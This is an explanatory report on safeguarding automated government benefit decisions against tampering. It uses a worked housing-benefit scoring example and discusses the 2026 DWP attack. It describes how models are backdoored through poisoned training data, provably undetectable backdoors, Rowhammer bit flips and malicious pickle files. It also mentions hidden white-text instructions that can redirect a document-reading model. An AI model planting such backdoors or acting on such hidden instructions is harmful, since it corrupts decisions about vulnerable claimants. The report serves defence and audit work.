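# Protecting automated government decisions from tampering: secure model storage and execution, pseudonymisation and codes of conduct

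## How an automated government decision is made and where it can be altered

In an automated government decision, a computer system makes or largely determines a public body's decision about a person or firm. Benefit agencies, tax offices, permit authorities and inspectorates use such systems because they have more cases than their staff can read closely. Older systems apply rules that programmers wrote one by one. Many newer ones include a machine-learning model, a program whose outputs depend on numbers (its weights) that a training process calculated from past cases.

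The weights, the software around them and the records that the model reads are all files on computers. Somebody who changes one of those files can change who gets a benefit while the law, the published policy and the application form stay the same. Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to the model, the software around it, its inputs or its outputs. The safeguards available to public bodies include controls on the stored model, protected hardware to run it on, records and proofs of what ran, pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifying data in the records), divided duties and codes of conduct. Some of these block a change and others only reveal it afterwards, but each leaves some routes for tampering open.

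### One claim, from form to letter

A hypothetical agency decides 200,000 housing-benefit claims a year, about 800 each working day. Its model gives each claim a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to meet the conditions for the benefit. The software immediately grants any claim that scores 70 or more. Claims that score below 70 go to an official, who sees the score and decides. In a normal year, the software grants 150,000 claims by itself and officials decide the other 50,000. Before the model went into service, the agency tested one exact version and authorised it for use, and this report calls that version the approved model.

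A tenant, Ms Brandt, applies in March. She pays 900 a month in rent, declares a monthly income of 1,500 and moved in eight months ago. The software fetches her tax record, her entry in the population register and any earlier claims. It uses these records and her form to compute the model's numerical inputs, called features. Her features are the rent as a share of the income in the tax record (0.6), the months at the address (8) and the number of mismatches between her declared income and the tax record (0).

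Then the software runs the model on her case, a step that engineers call inference. Real models can have millions or billions of weights. The agency's has four, which makes it possible to follow the sum by hand:

score = 40 + 50 × (rent ÷ income) + 0.5 × (months at address) − 15 × (mismatches)

For Ms Brandt this comes to 40 + 30 + 4 − 0 = 74. The software compares 74 with the threshold of 70 and grants the claim. It writes the decision, the monthly amount and her bank details to a case database, passes an order to the payment system and sends her a letter.

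### Where somebody could change the outcome

Each step offers a different place to interfere, and small changes are enough.

| Step | A possible change | Effect on Ms Brandt's claim | Who is well placed to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching records | Raise her income in the tax record to 1,800 | Her rent share falls to 0.5 and a mismatch appears. She scores 54, and the claim goes to an official | An official who can edit records, a database administrator, an outside attacker with a stolen login |
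| Computing features | Rewrite the code so that it ignores 150 of service charges in her rent | She scores 69, and the claim goes to an official | The software supplier, an administrator |
| Scoring | Lower the weight on rent share from 50 to 40 | She scores 68, and the claim goes to an official | The supplier that trains the model, an administrator who can replace the file |
| Applying the threshold | Raise it from 70 to 75 | Her 74 is no longer enough | An administrator, an official with rights over the settings |
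| Storing the result | Overwrite the decision or the bank account | The model and the rule worked properly, and she still gets no money | A database administrator, an official, an outside attacker |
| Sending the letter | Hold the letter back, or send a false one | She misses the deadline for an appeal, or gives her bank details to a stranger | The mailing supplier, an outside attacker |

Scores of 68 and 69 look ordinary. An official who opens the file sees a claim that fell just short of the threshold, and has no reason to suspect the weight or line of code that produced the score.

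The changes also differ in how many people they affect. A false entry in the tax record harms one applicant, while a new threshold applies to everyone. If 3% of claims score between 70 and 74, raising the threshold to 75 moves 6,000 claims a year from immediate payment into the queue. Tampering can also favour somebody. A supplier could build a backdoor into the model that gives a bonus to claims naming a certain landlord and leaves the treatment of all other claims unchanged.

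The people in the right-hand column start with very different levels of access. An outside attacker has none and needs a stolen password, a flaw in the software or a way in through a supplier. An attacker who gains an administrator's rights can do whatever an administrator can. Officials already have permission to open and edit cases, though usually one at a time and under their own names. Administrators run the servers and databases and can often read and write everything on them, including the logs of their own actions. Ordinary access controls therefore give little protection against administrators, who also set those controls. A supplier may never log in to the agency's machines, but its changes reach them through routine updates that the agency installs itself.

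Without a bribe or a break-in, the applicant controls only the form and the attached documents, but that can still be enough to alter the decision.

### Crafted inputs and bad rules

Suppose another tenant has an income of 1,500, a rent of 750 and four months at the address. The claim scores 40 + 25 + 2 = 67, three points short of the 70 needed. The tenant has heard how the scoring works and asks the landlord to move 90 of monthly service charges into the rent. The new contract is genuine, and it raises the rent share to 0.56 and the score to exactly 70.

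A crafted input, usually called an "adversarial example" in the research literature, is one that somebody designs to get a particular output from an unaltered model. In 2013 researchers made image classifiers mislabel photographs by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. A language model that reads the documents attached to a claim has a comparable weakness. An applicant can add a sentence in white type on a white page telling the model to treat the income as verified, and the model may act on it. The applicant doesn't need to see the model's weights, because it can be enough to submit many applications with small variations and note which ones succeed.

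Throughout all this, every file on the agency's servers still matches the approved version, so checking the files catches nothing. The remedies are cross-checks against other records, limits on repeat applications, and models that engineers have trained and tested on hostile inputs. File checks also miss a forged payslip, because the software processes it as designed. But if someone edits Ms Brandt's form after she has sent it, that is tampering with an input, because the editor, unlike her, had no authority to fill it in.

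Authority also separates tampering from a bad rule. If the agency's head raises the threshold to 75 through the proper procedure, that is policy, though it may be unwise or unlawful. The same change is tampering if an administrator makes it without telling anyone, even though applicants get identical letters in both cases.

Some of the worst failures of automated government decisions came from rules that computers and officials applied as intended. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme spread welfare recipients' yearly income evenly over fortnights and demanded repayment of debts that many of them did not owe. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, in part by using a risk model that counted the lack of Dutch nationality against applicants. Protection against tampering would not have helped these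 people. A check on Robodebt's software, for example, would have confirmed that the government was running the program it had chosen.

### Integrity and the basic tools for checking it

Security specialists distinguish three properties of a secure system. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data, the model or a decision without authority. Availability means that the system works when people need it. A system can lose one of these properties and keep the others. For example, a thief who copies the agency's whole database breaches confidentiality but does not change any decisions. An administrator who edits one of the model's weights without authority can make thousands of decisions wrong without disclosing any data or interrupting the service.

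Encryption, the best-known security tool, mainly protects confidentiality. It makes a file unreadable to anyone without the right key, a long secret number that software generates at random. With some ciphers, someone who cannot read an encrypted file can still usefully change it, though people often assume otherwise. A stream cipher combines each bit of the file with one secret bit, so flipping a bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted file. An attacker who knows where the 4 stands in a payment of 450 can turn it into a 9 by flipping three bits, without the key. The agency's software then decrypts the file and pays 950. Modern systems usually add a check value that exposes such a change, but the agency has to choose a system with this protection.

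The basic tool for checking integrity is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing any bit of it, even in a single model weight, gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as the first. The agency can therefore record the model's hash on the day it approves the model, then recompute the hash every morning and check that it matches.

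The morning check is reliable only if the noted hash is protected from alteration. If an administrator can replace both the model and the noted hash, they can compute a new hash for the altered file and record it in place of the original, and the check will still pass.

A digital signature closes part of that gap. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. To sign a model, software computes the file's hash and uses the private key to produce a signature that is valid only for that hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. An administrator without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered model, but the check helps only if the administrator also cannot replace the public key or turn the check off. A signature will still be valid if the supplier builds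 the hidden landlord bonus into the model before signing it, because signing does not involve checking what the model does.

### The attack on the UK Department for Work and Pensions

Outsiders may learn little about the integrity of a government system after an intrusion, as a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) shows. The DWP is the country's largest department by spending and pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. It detected the attack on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026. The next morning it announced in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) that it had taken some services offline as a precaution. On Saturday it confirmed that the attack was deliberate and spoke of "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems", according to *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026).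 This wording leaves open whether the attempt succeeded.

The charity Citizens Advice, in *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, listed the services affected by the outage as Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit), two other benefits for people out of work or unable to work, the State Pension, Pension Credit, Carer's Allowance, three disability benefits and Tell Us Once, the service for reporting a death. Universal Credit came back online on 2 December, but pensions and Personal Independence Payment, one of the disability benefits, stayed offline, according to *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a timeline by the news aggregator Semblen. A day later, *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026) reported that access might come and go at first, and that the department had promised nobody would lose money over things they could not do during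 the outage.

The department said throughout that regular benefits and pensions would be paid as normal. Semblen reports that DWP insiders told the Guardian that staff would already have sent that Friday's payments earlier in the week, so the department's statement is weak evidence about the state of its systems on the first day. Some claimants reported missed or late payments, though the only source for this here is a secondary one, Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*. Steve Darling, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked how many payments of each type the department had missed each day. The minister Sir Stephen Timms replied on 7 December that regular payments were continuing as normal, but gave no number (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

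The government also attributed the attack to AI, with varying confidence. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity pointed to AI tools, and later in the same answer said "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Downing Street's statement that day used the weaker word "suggested". As Martin (2026) noted in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the intrusion itself, and the government named no suspect. Shortly before the attack, the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's technical authority on cyber security, had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. It added that these attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that organisations needed to get the basics right. An agency with a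 scoring model therefore faces more frequent attacks from outside, but through known kinds of weakness.

Official statements about data concerned confidentiality. The department said it had "no evidence of customer data loss", and Burnham said much the same, although some of the affected systems held personal data. Neither statement rules out a change to a record. Someone who edits an income figure, or the bank account on a claim, removes no data, so a search for stolen data may not find the edit. By 7 December the department had announced no altered record or decision, and the press accounts of the attack described none, which is mildly reassuring. Burnham had ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, but the department had not published any comparison of its records with copies from before the attack.

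The public record does establish a loss of availability, which the department chose in order to protect the rest. This also changed how information entered the system. Self-employed people on Universal Credit must report their earnings every month, and the department needs the figures to process their payments. With the website down, it asked them to come to a jobcentre or had a case manager phone them, as the minister Lilian Greenwood explained in a second answer of 7 December, under the same title in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Officials now handled figures that claimants would have typed in themselves, which added a point at which someone could mishear or change them. Citizens Advice told people who reported changes by phone to write down what they had said, to whom and when, which would give them a record that nobody inside the department could edit.

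## What an altered model does, and why testing may miss it

An agency that suspects a change to its model will probably start by testing the model on cases with known answers. This catches clumsy changes but often misses a change that affects few claims, and it can fail completely if the person who made the change also chose which claims it would affect.

### Changing one weight, then the threshold

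The table applies the housing-benefit agency's scoring formula to six claims, starting with Ms Brandt's, in the approved version and two altered ones. The first altered version raises the penalty for a mismatch from 15 to 25. The second keeps the approved weights but raises the threshold from 70 to 75.

| Claim | Rent ÷ income | Months | Mismatches | Approved model | Penalty of 25 | Threshold of 75 |
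|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Ms Brandt) | 0.6 | 8 | 0 | 74, paid | 74, paid | 74, to an official |
| B | 0.5 | 12 | 0 | 71, paid | 71, paid | 71, to an official |
| C | 0.8 | 20 | 1 | 75, paid | 65, to an official | 75, paid |
| D | 0.7 | 40 | 1 | 80, paid | 70, paid | 80, paid |
| E | 0.9 | 6 | 0 | 88, paid | 88, paid | 88, paid |
| F | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 60, to an official | 60, to an official | 60, to an official |

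The heavier penalty takes ten points from C and D, but only C drops below 70. The new threshold affects Ms Brandt and B but not C.

Suppose the agency tests its models on 10,000 old claims for which experienced officials have worked out the right answer. It counts a model as correct when it pays an eligible claim at once or sends an ineligible one to an official. The approved model is correct on 9,000 claims, or 90%. With the heavier penalty, the scores of 100 claims drop below 70. Seventy of these claims are eligible, so the altered model now gets them wrong. The other 30 are ineligible claims that the approved model paid by mistake, and the altered model gets them right. Overall, the altered model gets 40 fewer claims right, which lowers accuracy to 89.6%.

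The new threshold moves 300 of the 10,000 claims. If 190 of them were eligible and 110 were not, accuracy falls to 89.2%. Over a year, even the heavier penalty would send 2,000 more claims to officials. Yet a drop of less than one point is easy to dismiss as chance. If the agency draws a fresh sample of 1,000 claims each quarter, the measured accuracy of an unchanged model typically varies by about one point.

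A better test than measuring accuracy is to keep the approved model's scores on the 10,000 old claims, run the current model on the same claims and compare the scores one by one. The heavier penalty then shows up on every claim with a mismatch, including those whose outcome stayed the same. The agency has to compare outcomes too, because changing the threshold would not change the scores. The test is easy to run every night and doesn't require anyone to judge who deserves the benefit, but it covers only the kinds of claim in the test set.

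### Backdoors and poisoned training data

A backdoor, such as the hidden bonus for one landlord's claims, exploits that weakness because it acts only when the input contains a chosen trigger, here the landlord's name. Anyone reading the agency's short formula could spot a backdoor as an extra term. But a neural network may have billions of weights, and an inspector can't look up what any one of them is for.

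An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the finished model by poisoning the training data, which means adding or altering examples so that the model learns something false. If enough training claims that name the landlord are labelled "eligible" regardless of their other details, the trained model will tend to favour the landlord.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that only 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor into language models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet it took about the same number of poisoned documents to backdoor, which undermines the idea that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish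 after a trigger phrase, so a subtler behaviour may take more documents, and the figure doesn't carry over to a model that scores benefit claims.

When an agency retrains its model on recent decisions, applicants supply the form data, officials make the decisions used as labels, and a supplier may add data of its own. *Sicherheits- und Privatsphäre-Aspekte von KI-basierten E-Government-Diensten* (Danczul, 2022), a study of AI-based government services for an Austrian security centre, lists data poisoning among the threats and describes two checks: searching for outliers and analysing newly added data separately. These should catch poisoned data that looks unusual, but are less likely to catch genuine claims that a bribed official has approved, because each one looks like a normal case.

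Many agencies will also start from a model that someone else trained. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years researching hidden backdoors, or trojans, in its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concluded that it is impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public datasets and pre-trained models it relies on. A model can therefore be corrupt before the agency approves and signs it.

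TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to associate the two, and somebody who discovers this shortcut can use it as a trigger. A benefit model might likewise learn to favour wording that happened to be common in successful claims. A claimant who exploited that wording would be crafting an input, not tampering with the model. A tester who finds such a trigger may not be able to tell whether anyone planted it.

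### What a random audit finds

An auditor can examine the model's decisions instead of the model itself. Suppose a backdoor has altered 20 of the year's 200,000 decisions, and the auditor draws 1,000 at random. Each altered decision has a 99.5% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 20 are left out is about 0.995^20, or 90.5%. The audit therefore has about a 9.5% chance of finding at least one altered decision.

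| Decisions audited | Chance of finding at least one, if 20 are altered | Chance of finding at least one, if 6,000 are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 28,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Reviewing a hundred files is enough to detect the changed threshold, which affected 6,000 claims. Reviewers would need to check 28,000 files to be as confident of detecting the change that affected the landlord's 20 claims. If a careful review takes half an hour, that is 14,000 hours, or about a year's work for eight people.

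Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the auditor recognises every altered decision in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance of success with 10,000 files falls from 64% to about 40%. Running the case through the model again doesn't help when the backdoor is in the model, because it produces the same score. The auditor has to decide the claim afresh from the evidence and the law.

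Grouping the claims first is often more productive than drawing a larger sample. If the auditor groups decisions by landlord, bank account or adviser, 20 weak claims that share a landlord and all succeeded look strange. This works only if the auditor happens to group by the feature the attacker chose as a trigger.

### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Better tests can't solve the problem in general. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. It then charges applicants to tell them how to change the last digits of the amount they ask for so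 that the model approves the loan.

The first construction works on any model and uses a digital signature scheme. The altered model checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the output the attacker wants, and otherwise it gives the original model's output. A tester without the private key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered and original models differ. Someone who has seen several doctored applications can't make a new one, so the company can charge for every use. The proof assumes only that the signature scheme is secure, but it covers only testers who submit inputs and see the outputs. An inspector who reads the model's internals might find the signature check.

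The second result applies to such inspectors, but for a much narrower class of models. The inspector has all the weights and training data, and the company has run the agreed training method on the agreed data, tampering only with the random numbers that the method starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from a clean one in two cases. The first is models that use random Fourier features, a technique that passes the data through randomly chosen waves and then fits a single layer of weights. The second is simple neural networks with one hidden layer of random units. The proof for the first case assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem related to the geometry of high-dimensional lattices, is hard to solve. The proof for the second assumes that it is hard to find a faint sparse pattern in noisy data. Neither proof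 covers deep networks or the large language models behind chatbots.

The paper's theorems rule out a detector that works against every attacker, but a detector can still catch attackers who use less careful methods. The paper's summary, that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, is therefore broader than its theorems.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that if an attacker can teach a model to recognise a trigger using a common method, influencing training only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender can reconstruct the trigger rule by rerunning the training procedure. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the poisoning fails as well. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights,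 the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded with an easy secret rule, and both did no better than chance with a cryptographically hard one.

Kaneko's proof depends on having "as many labelled examples", but an agency that has never seen the trigger has none, and the proof doesn't help it find the first one. The proof also doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or rigs the random numbers. An outsider who slips bad cases into the data is therefore in a weaker position than a supplier who runs the training, so the agency should worry more about the supplier.

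Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the training ran correctly. This takes a lot of computation, and it suits a supplier that provides only computing power, not one hired for its expertise. The client could also train the delivered model a little further, but the signature-based backdoor can survive that. Finally, the client could add random noise to every input to mask the trigger, which works only if the client knows roughly how large the trigger is. Noise on a rent figure would also push some honest claims across the threshold.

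### How well detectors work

Detectors find many of the backdoors that researchers plant in experiments. According to Reese and colleagues, two approaches stood out in TrojAI's competitions. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's numbers without running it. It is fast and worked best on small models when testers had clean models to compare them with, but in large models the signal became too faint. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the programme ended without solving the problem for large language models.

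Language models tend to memorise odd training examples, and Microsoft's scanner Trigger in the Haystack, published in 2026, uses this to find backdoors. It draws text from a model, looks for recurring strings and ranks them as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still make no errors on 13 about 5% of the time.

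The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. This kind of trigger is a way of writing rather than a specific string, so the scanner may find no repeated text.

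A backdoor detector's false alarms can depend on how a supplier trains its models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a detector that examines how fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, has changed the weights. The detector flagged every backdoored model, but it also flagged two of six clean ones. Both had been trained with a lower learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and they were flagged until the researchers rescaled the measurements. The margin between backdoored and clean models was narrower on other model families, and for one of them the threshold was based on a single clean model. An agency would want to see such a detector's error rate on its own supplier's models before using it to reject one.

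If the supplier lets the agency query the model but not inspect it, the tools for detecting backdoors are weaker. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed the outputs of six language models back to them as new inputs. This found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds on backdoored versions and raised a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds on clean versions. A tester can run many rounds, so even a low detection rate is useful, but a search that finds nothing isn't much reassurance.

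Other detectors check each input as it arrives. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested this approach on backdoored language models, one of which misbehaved only if a user's biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. In one set of tests, the method reached an AUROC of 0.987 to 0.992, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen triggered input a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

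Because triggered claims are rare, even a detector this accurate would flag mostly innocent ones. With an AUROC of about 0.99, it might catch 95% of triggered claims and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. At the housing-benefit agency, it would catch 19 of the 20 triggered claims but also flag 9,999 innocent ones. Officials would have to review about 10,000 files, as in the larger random audit, but would find 19 triggered claims instead of an expected one. This is a real improvement for an agency that can spare the staff.

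Reese and colleagues describe removing a known backdoor completely, without damaging the model's normal performance, as an unsolved problem. They warn that traces may remain after a repair. It is safer to discard the model and train a new one on data the agency trusts.

### Changes in the computer's memory

Another kind of attack changes the model's weights in memory, where the software copies them from disk to run the model. The change affects every decision made until the software restarts. The file on disk still has the approved hash, and a restart loads the clean weights again, erasing the evidence.

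A change to a single bit can be enough. Computers often store a weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent *e* and 23 for a fraction *f*. For most numbers the value, apart from its sign, is

(1 + *f*) × 2^(*e* − 127)

In the agency's formula, the weight on months at the address is 0.5, which has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit turns 126 into 254 and the weight into 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Everybody who had lived at their address for a month or more would then pass the threshold, and staff would soon notice. Flipping the last exponent bit instead turns 0.5 into 1, so a tenant of 20 months gains ten points, which is much harder to notice.

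Attackers can cause such flips without permission to write to the affected memory. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows so rapidly that charge leaks from cells in neighbouring rows, and a few bits there flip. The program has to run on the same machine as the model, but it needs no special rights. Researchers had known of this effect in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a graphics card, the kind of processor that runs most large models.

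They used an NVIDIA A6000 card and found eight bits they could flip. They then attacked five well-known image classifiers with 16-bit weights. One flip in the top exponent bit cut average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%, while flips in the fraction made almost no difference. None of the eight bits was in a position to seriously harm 32-bit weights. Two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080, showed no flips.

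GPUHammer damages a model so badly that anyone would notice. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) present OneFlip, an attack that installs a backdoor by flipping one bit and leaves the model's other behaviour almost unchanged. They ran it on two desktop computers with common types of memory, against image classifiers with 32-bit weights. On average, the classifiers gave 99.6% of images containing the backdoor's trigger the label that the attacker had chosen, and their accuracy on normal images fell by 0.06 percentage points.

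| Attack and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip | Triggered images that got the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, ResNet50 (everyday objects) | 80.26% | 0.08% | No trigger |
| OneFlip, ResNet-18 (small photographs) | 87.45% | 87.44% | 99.96% |
| OneFlip, VGG-16 (road signs) | 90.85% | 90.69% | 99.35% |

An accuracy test would not detect the alteration in the second row. Li and colleagues also released a sample model so that others could check the result. The alteration lowers its accuracy from about 86.43% to 86.40%, and the trigger works every time.

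They nevertheless judged the practical risk to be low, because the attacker must know the model's weights and run a program on the same physical machine. *ROBBIN* (2026) also questions the earlier attacks, because each memory chip has its own set of bits that will flip, and hammering often flips others by accident. A stray flip in an exponent can ruin the model and reveal the attack. On this view, published success rates tend to reflect one lucky outcome on one device. *ROBBIN* instead designs the backdoor around the flips that a particular chip allows, which would make such attacks more dependable.

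The standard defence is error-correcting memory, which stores enough extra check bits to repair one flipped bit in a small block or detect two. On the A6000, it would have stopped GPUHammer. It used about 6.5% of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, so many operators leave it off.

Error correction no longer suffices on the A6000. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to hammer memory much harder and got between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. At that rate, several flips sometimes land in one block. With error correction switched on, the A6000 suffered an error it couldn't repair about once an hour, and each one put the card out of action until a reset. In some cases, after about four days of preparation, the researchers gained administrator rights over the whole computer.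 An attacker with those rights can replace the model instead of flipping bits in a weight. Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ECC.fail*, also mounted Rowhammer attacks on servers whose ordinary memory had error correction.

GPUThor caused no bit flips on the newer cards tested, or on those with a different type of memory. It recommends stronger error correction and memory that counts accesses to each row, both of which depend on manufacturers. Meanwhile, an agency can watch the card's count of corrected errors for a sudden rise, though the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. It can also refuse to share its hardware with strangers. For an agency that runs a small model on its own server, this removes most of the danger from outsiders, who would first have to break in.

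The agency can also recompute the hash of the weights in memory while the model is running. Li and colleagues object that an attacker can flip a bit between two checks, and that frequent checks use up processor time and memory bandwidth. They give no figures, but the load depends mainly on the model's size. A processor core can hash very roughly a gigabyte a second. It would hash a scoring model of a few megabytes in milliseconds, so an agency with 800 claims a day could check before and after every decision. A language model of 100 gigabytes would take one core a minute or two.

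As another check, the agency can run each day's claims again overnight on a separate computer. If a bit has flipped in the first computer's memory, the two sets of scores will differ. This check will not detect a backdoor in the model file, because both computers load the same file.

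## Protecting the stored model

Most checks for an altered model compare it with a copy that the agency knows to be good, so the agency has to keep such a copy and be able to show that the files on its servers match it. Software companies have signed their programs for decades, and the same tools work for models. But models bring extra difficulties because they can be very large, many come from unknown sources online, and files in some formats run code as soon as a program opens them.

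### Listing the models in use

An agency can't check a model it doesn't know it is running. In November 2026, a UK minister told Parliament in a written answer that the government does not centrally track the models its departments use, so an MP who wants to know about a particular kind of model has to ask each department. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked departments about open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) from developers in China. The Department for Work and Pensions replied on 26 November that it used none (UK Parliament). The Foreign Office said only that it doesn't make Chinese open-weight generative models available to staff on its cloud platforms (UK Parliament, *China*, 2026). That answer doesn't cover a scoring model on the department's own server or a model inside a supplier's product.

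The UK has a public list of some government algorithms. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) records that when an MP asked in February whether a register of AI systems existed, the minister Ian Murray pointed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Under this standard, departments publish descriptions of tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public. These descriptions inform citizens, but an engineer needs a hash to check whether a model file on a server is the approved version.

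The problem exists in the United States as well as Britain. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It grouped some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

To support integrity checks, an inventory must record each model's hash, its parent model, the servers that run it, the decisions it affects and the official responsible for it. The parent model matters because a backdoor in a popular model may carry over to every model built on it. When someone discovers such a backdoor, an agency with a good inventory can find the affected models in minutes. To find unlisted models, the agency can search its servers for files in common model formats and look up their hashes. It can also require suppliers to declare the models inside their products.

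### From arrival to retirement

The housing-benefit agency's model passes through nine steps, each with its own check.

| Step | What the agency checks | Program | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The supplier's signature | Signature verifier | Reject the file and contact the supplier |
| Scan | The file format, and any code in the file | Model scanner | Isolate the file |
| Test | Accuracy, and scores on the 10,000 old claims | The agency's test program | Send the model back to its developers |
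| Hashing | That the tested files are the ones received | Hashing tool | Start again from the received copy |
| Signing | That the responsible official has approved this version | Signing tool | Withhold the signature, so that no server loads the model |
| Storage | That nobody has changed a stored version | Model registry | Restore the offline copy and investigate |
| Fetching | The agency's signature and the version number | Deployment program | Keep the version already in service |
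| Loading | The hashes of the files in memory | Scoring software | Send all claims to officials |
| Retirement | That no server still runs the old version | Inventory search | Remove it and review its recent decisions |

If the model failed its check at loading, officials would have to decide all 800 daily claims, instead of their usual 200 or so, until engineers restored it. An attacker could cause this by damaging the file. The software still shouldn't use a model that fails its check, because a backlog is easier to clear than thousands of wrong decisions are to correct.

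### Formats that can run code

To store a trained model, a program has to turn objects in memory into a file. Python, the language of most machine-learning software, has a built-in method for this called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects. One kind of instruction fetches a function by name, and another calls the function with values from the file.

This is useful for complicated objects, but it also lets an attacker call functions that have nothing to do with the model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple attack in which the file calls Python's function for running operating-system commands with a command the attacker chose. The command runs while the model is loading, before anyone has used it to score a claim, and has all the rights of the account that opened the file.

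A safetensors file contains only data, with no instructions to run. It begins with the length of its header. The header lists each block of weights by name, with its number type, dimensions and position, and the rest of the file is the weights. The agency's scoring model has four 32-bit weights, which take up 16 bytes. A program that opens the file only copies numbers into memory, unless the program itself has a flaw. GGUF, a common format for running language models on ordinary computers, also holds only data.

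A safetensors file can still contain a backdoor, because a backdoor can exist entirely in the weights. Some models also come with separate Python files, which the loading software runs if the user allows it. The agency should either refuse to run these files or review them as it would any other program. If a supplier offers only a pickle file, an engineer can open it on a computer isolated from any network, save the weights as safetensors and check that both versions give the same scores.

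Restricted loaders offer a partial solution. They open pickle files but allow only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has restricted loading by default since version 2.6, as Hive Security notes. But these loaders block harmless models that need an unlisted function. One of them, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its evaluation, according to Qin and colleagues. An engineer with a deadline may then turn off the restriction.

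### Malicious files that scanners missed

Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

A scanner checks a pickle file for dangerous functions before anyone loads it. Attackers have got past scanners by changing how they package the file. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face in 7z archives instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP. The site's scanner, PickleScan, hadn't flagged either, probably because of the packaging. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, the site quickly removed the models, and changes to PickleScan made it better at finding malicious code in broken pickle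 files.

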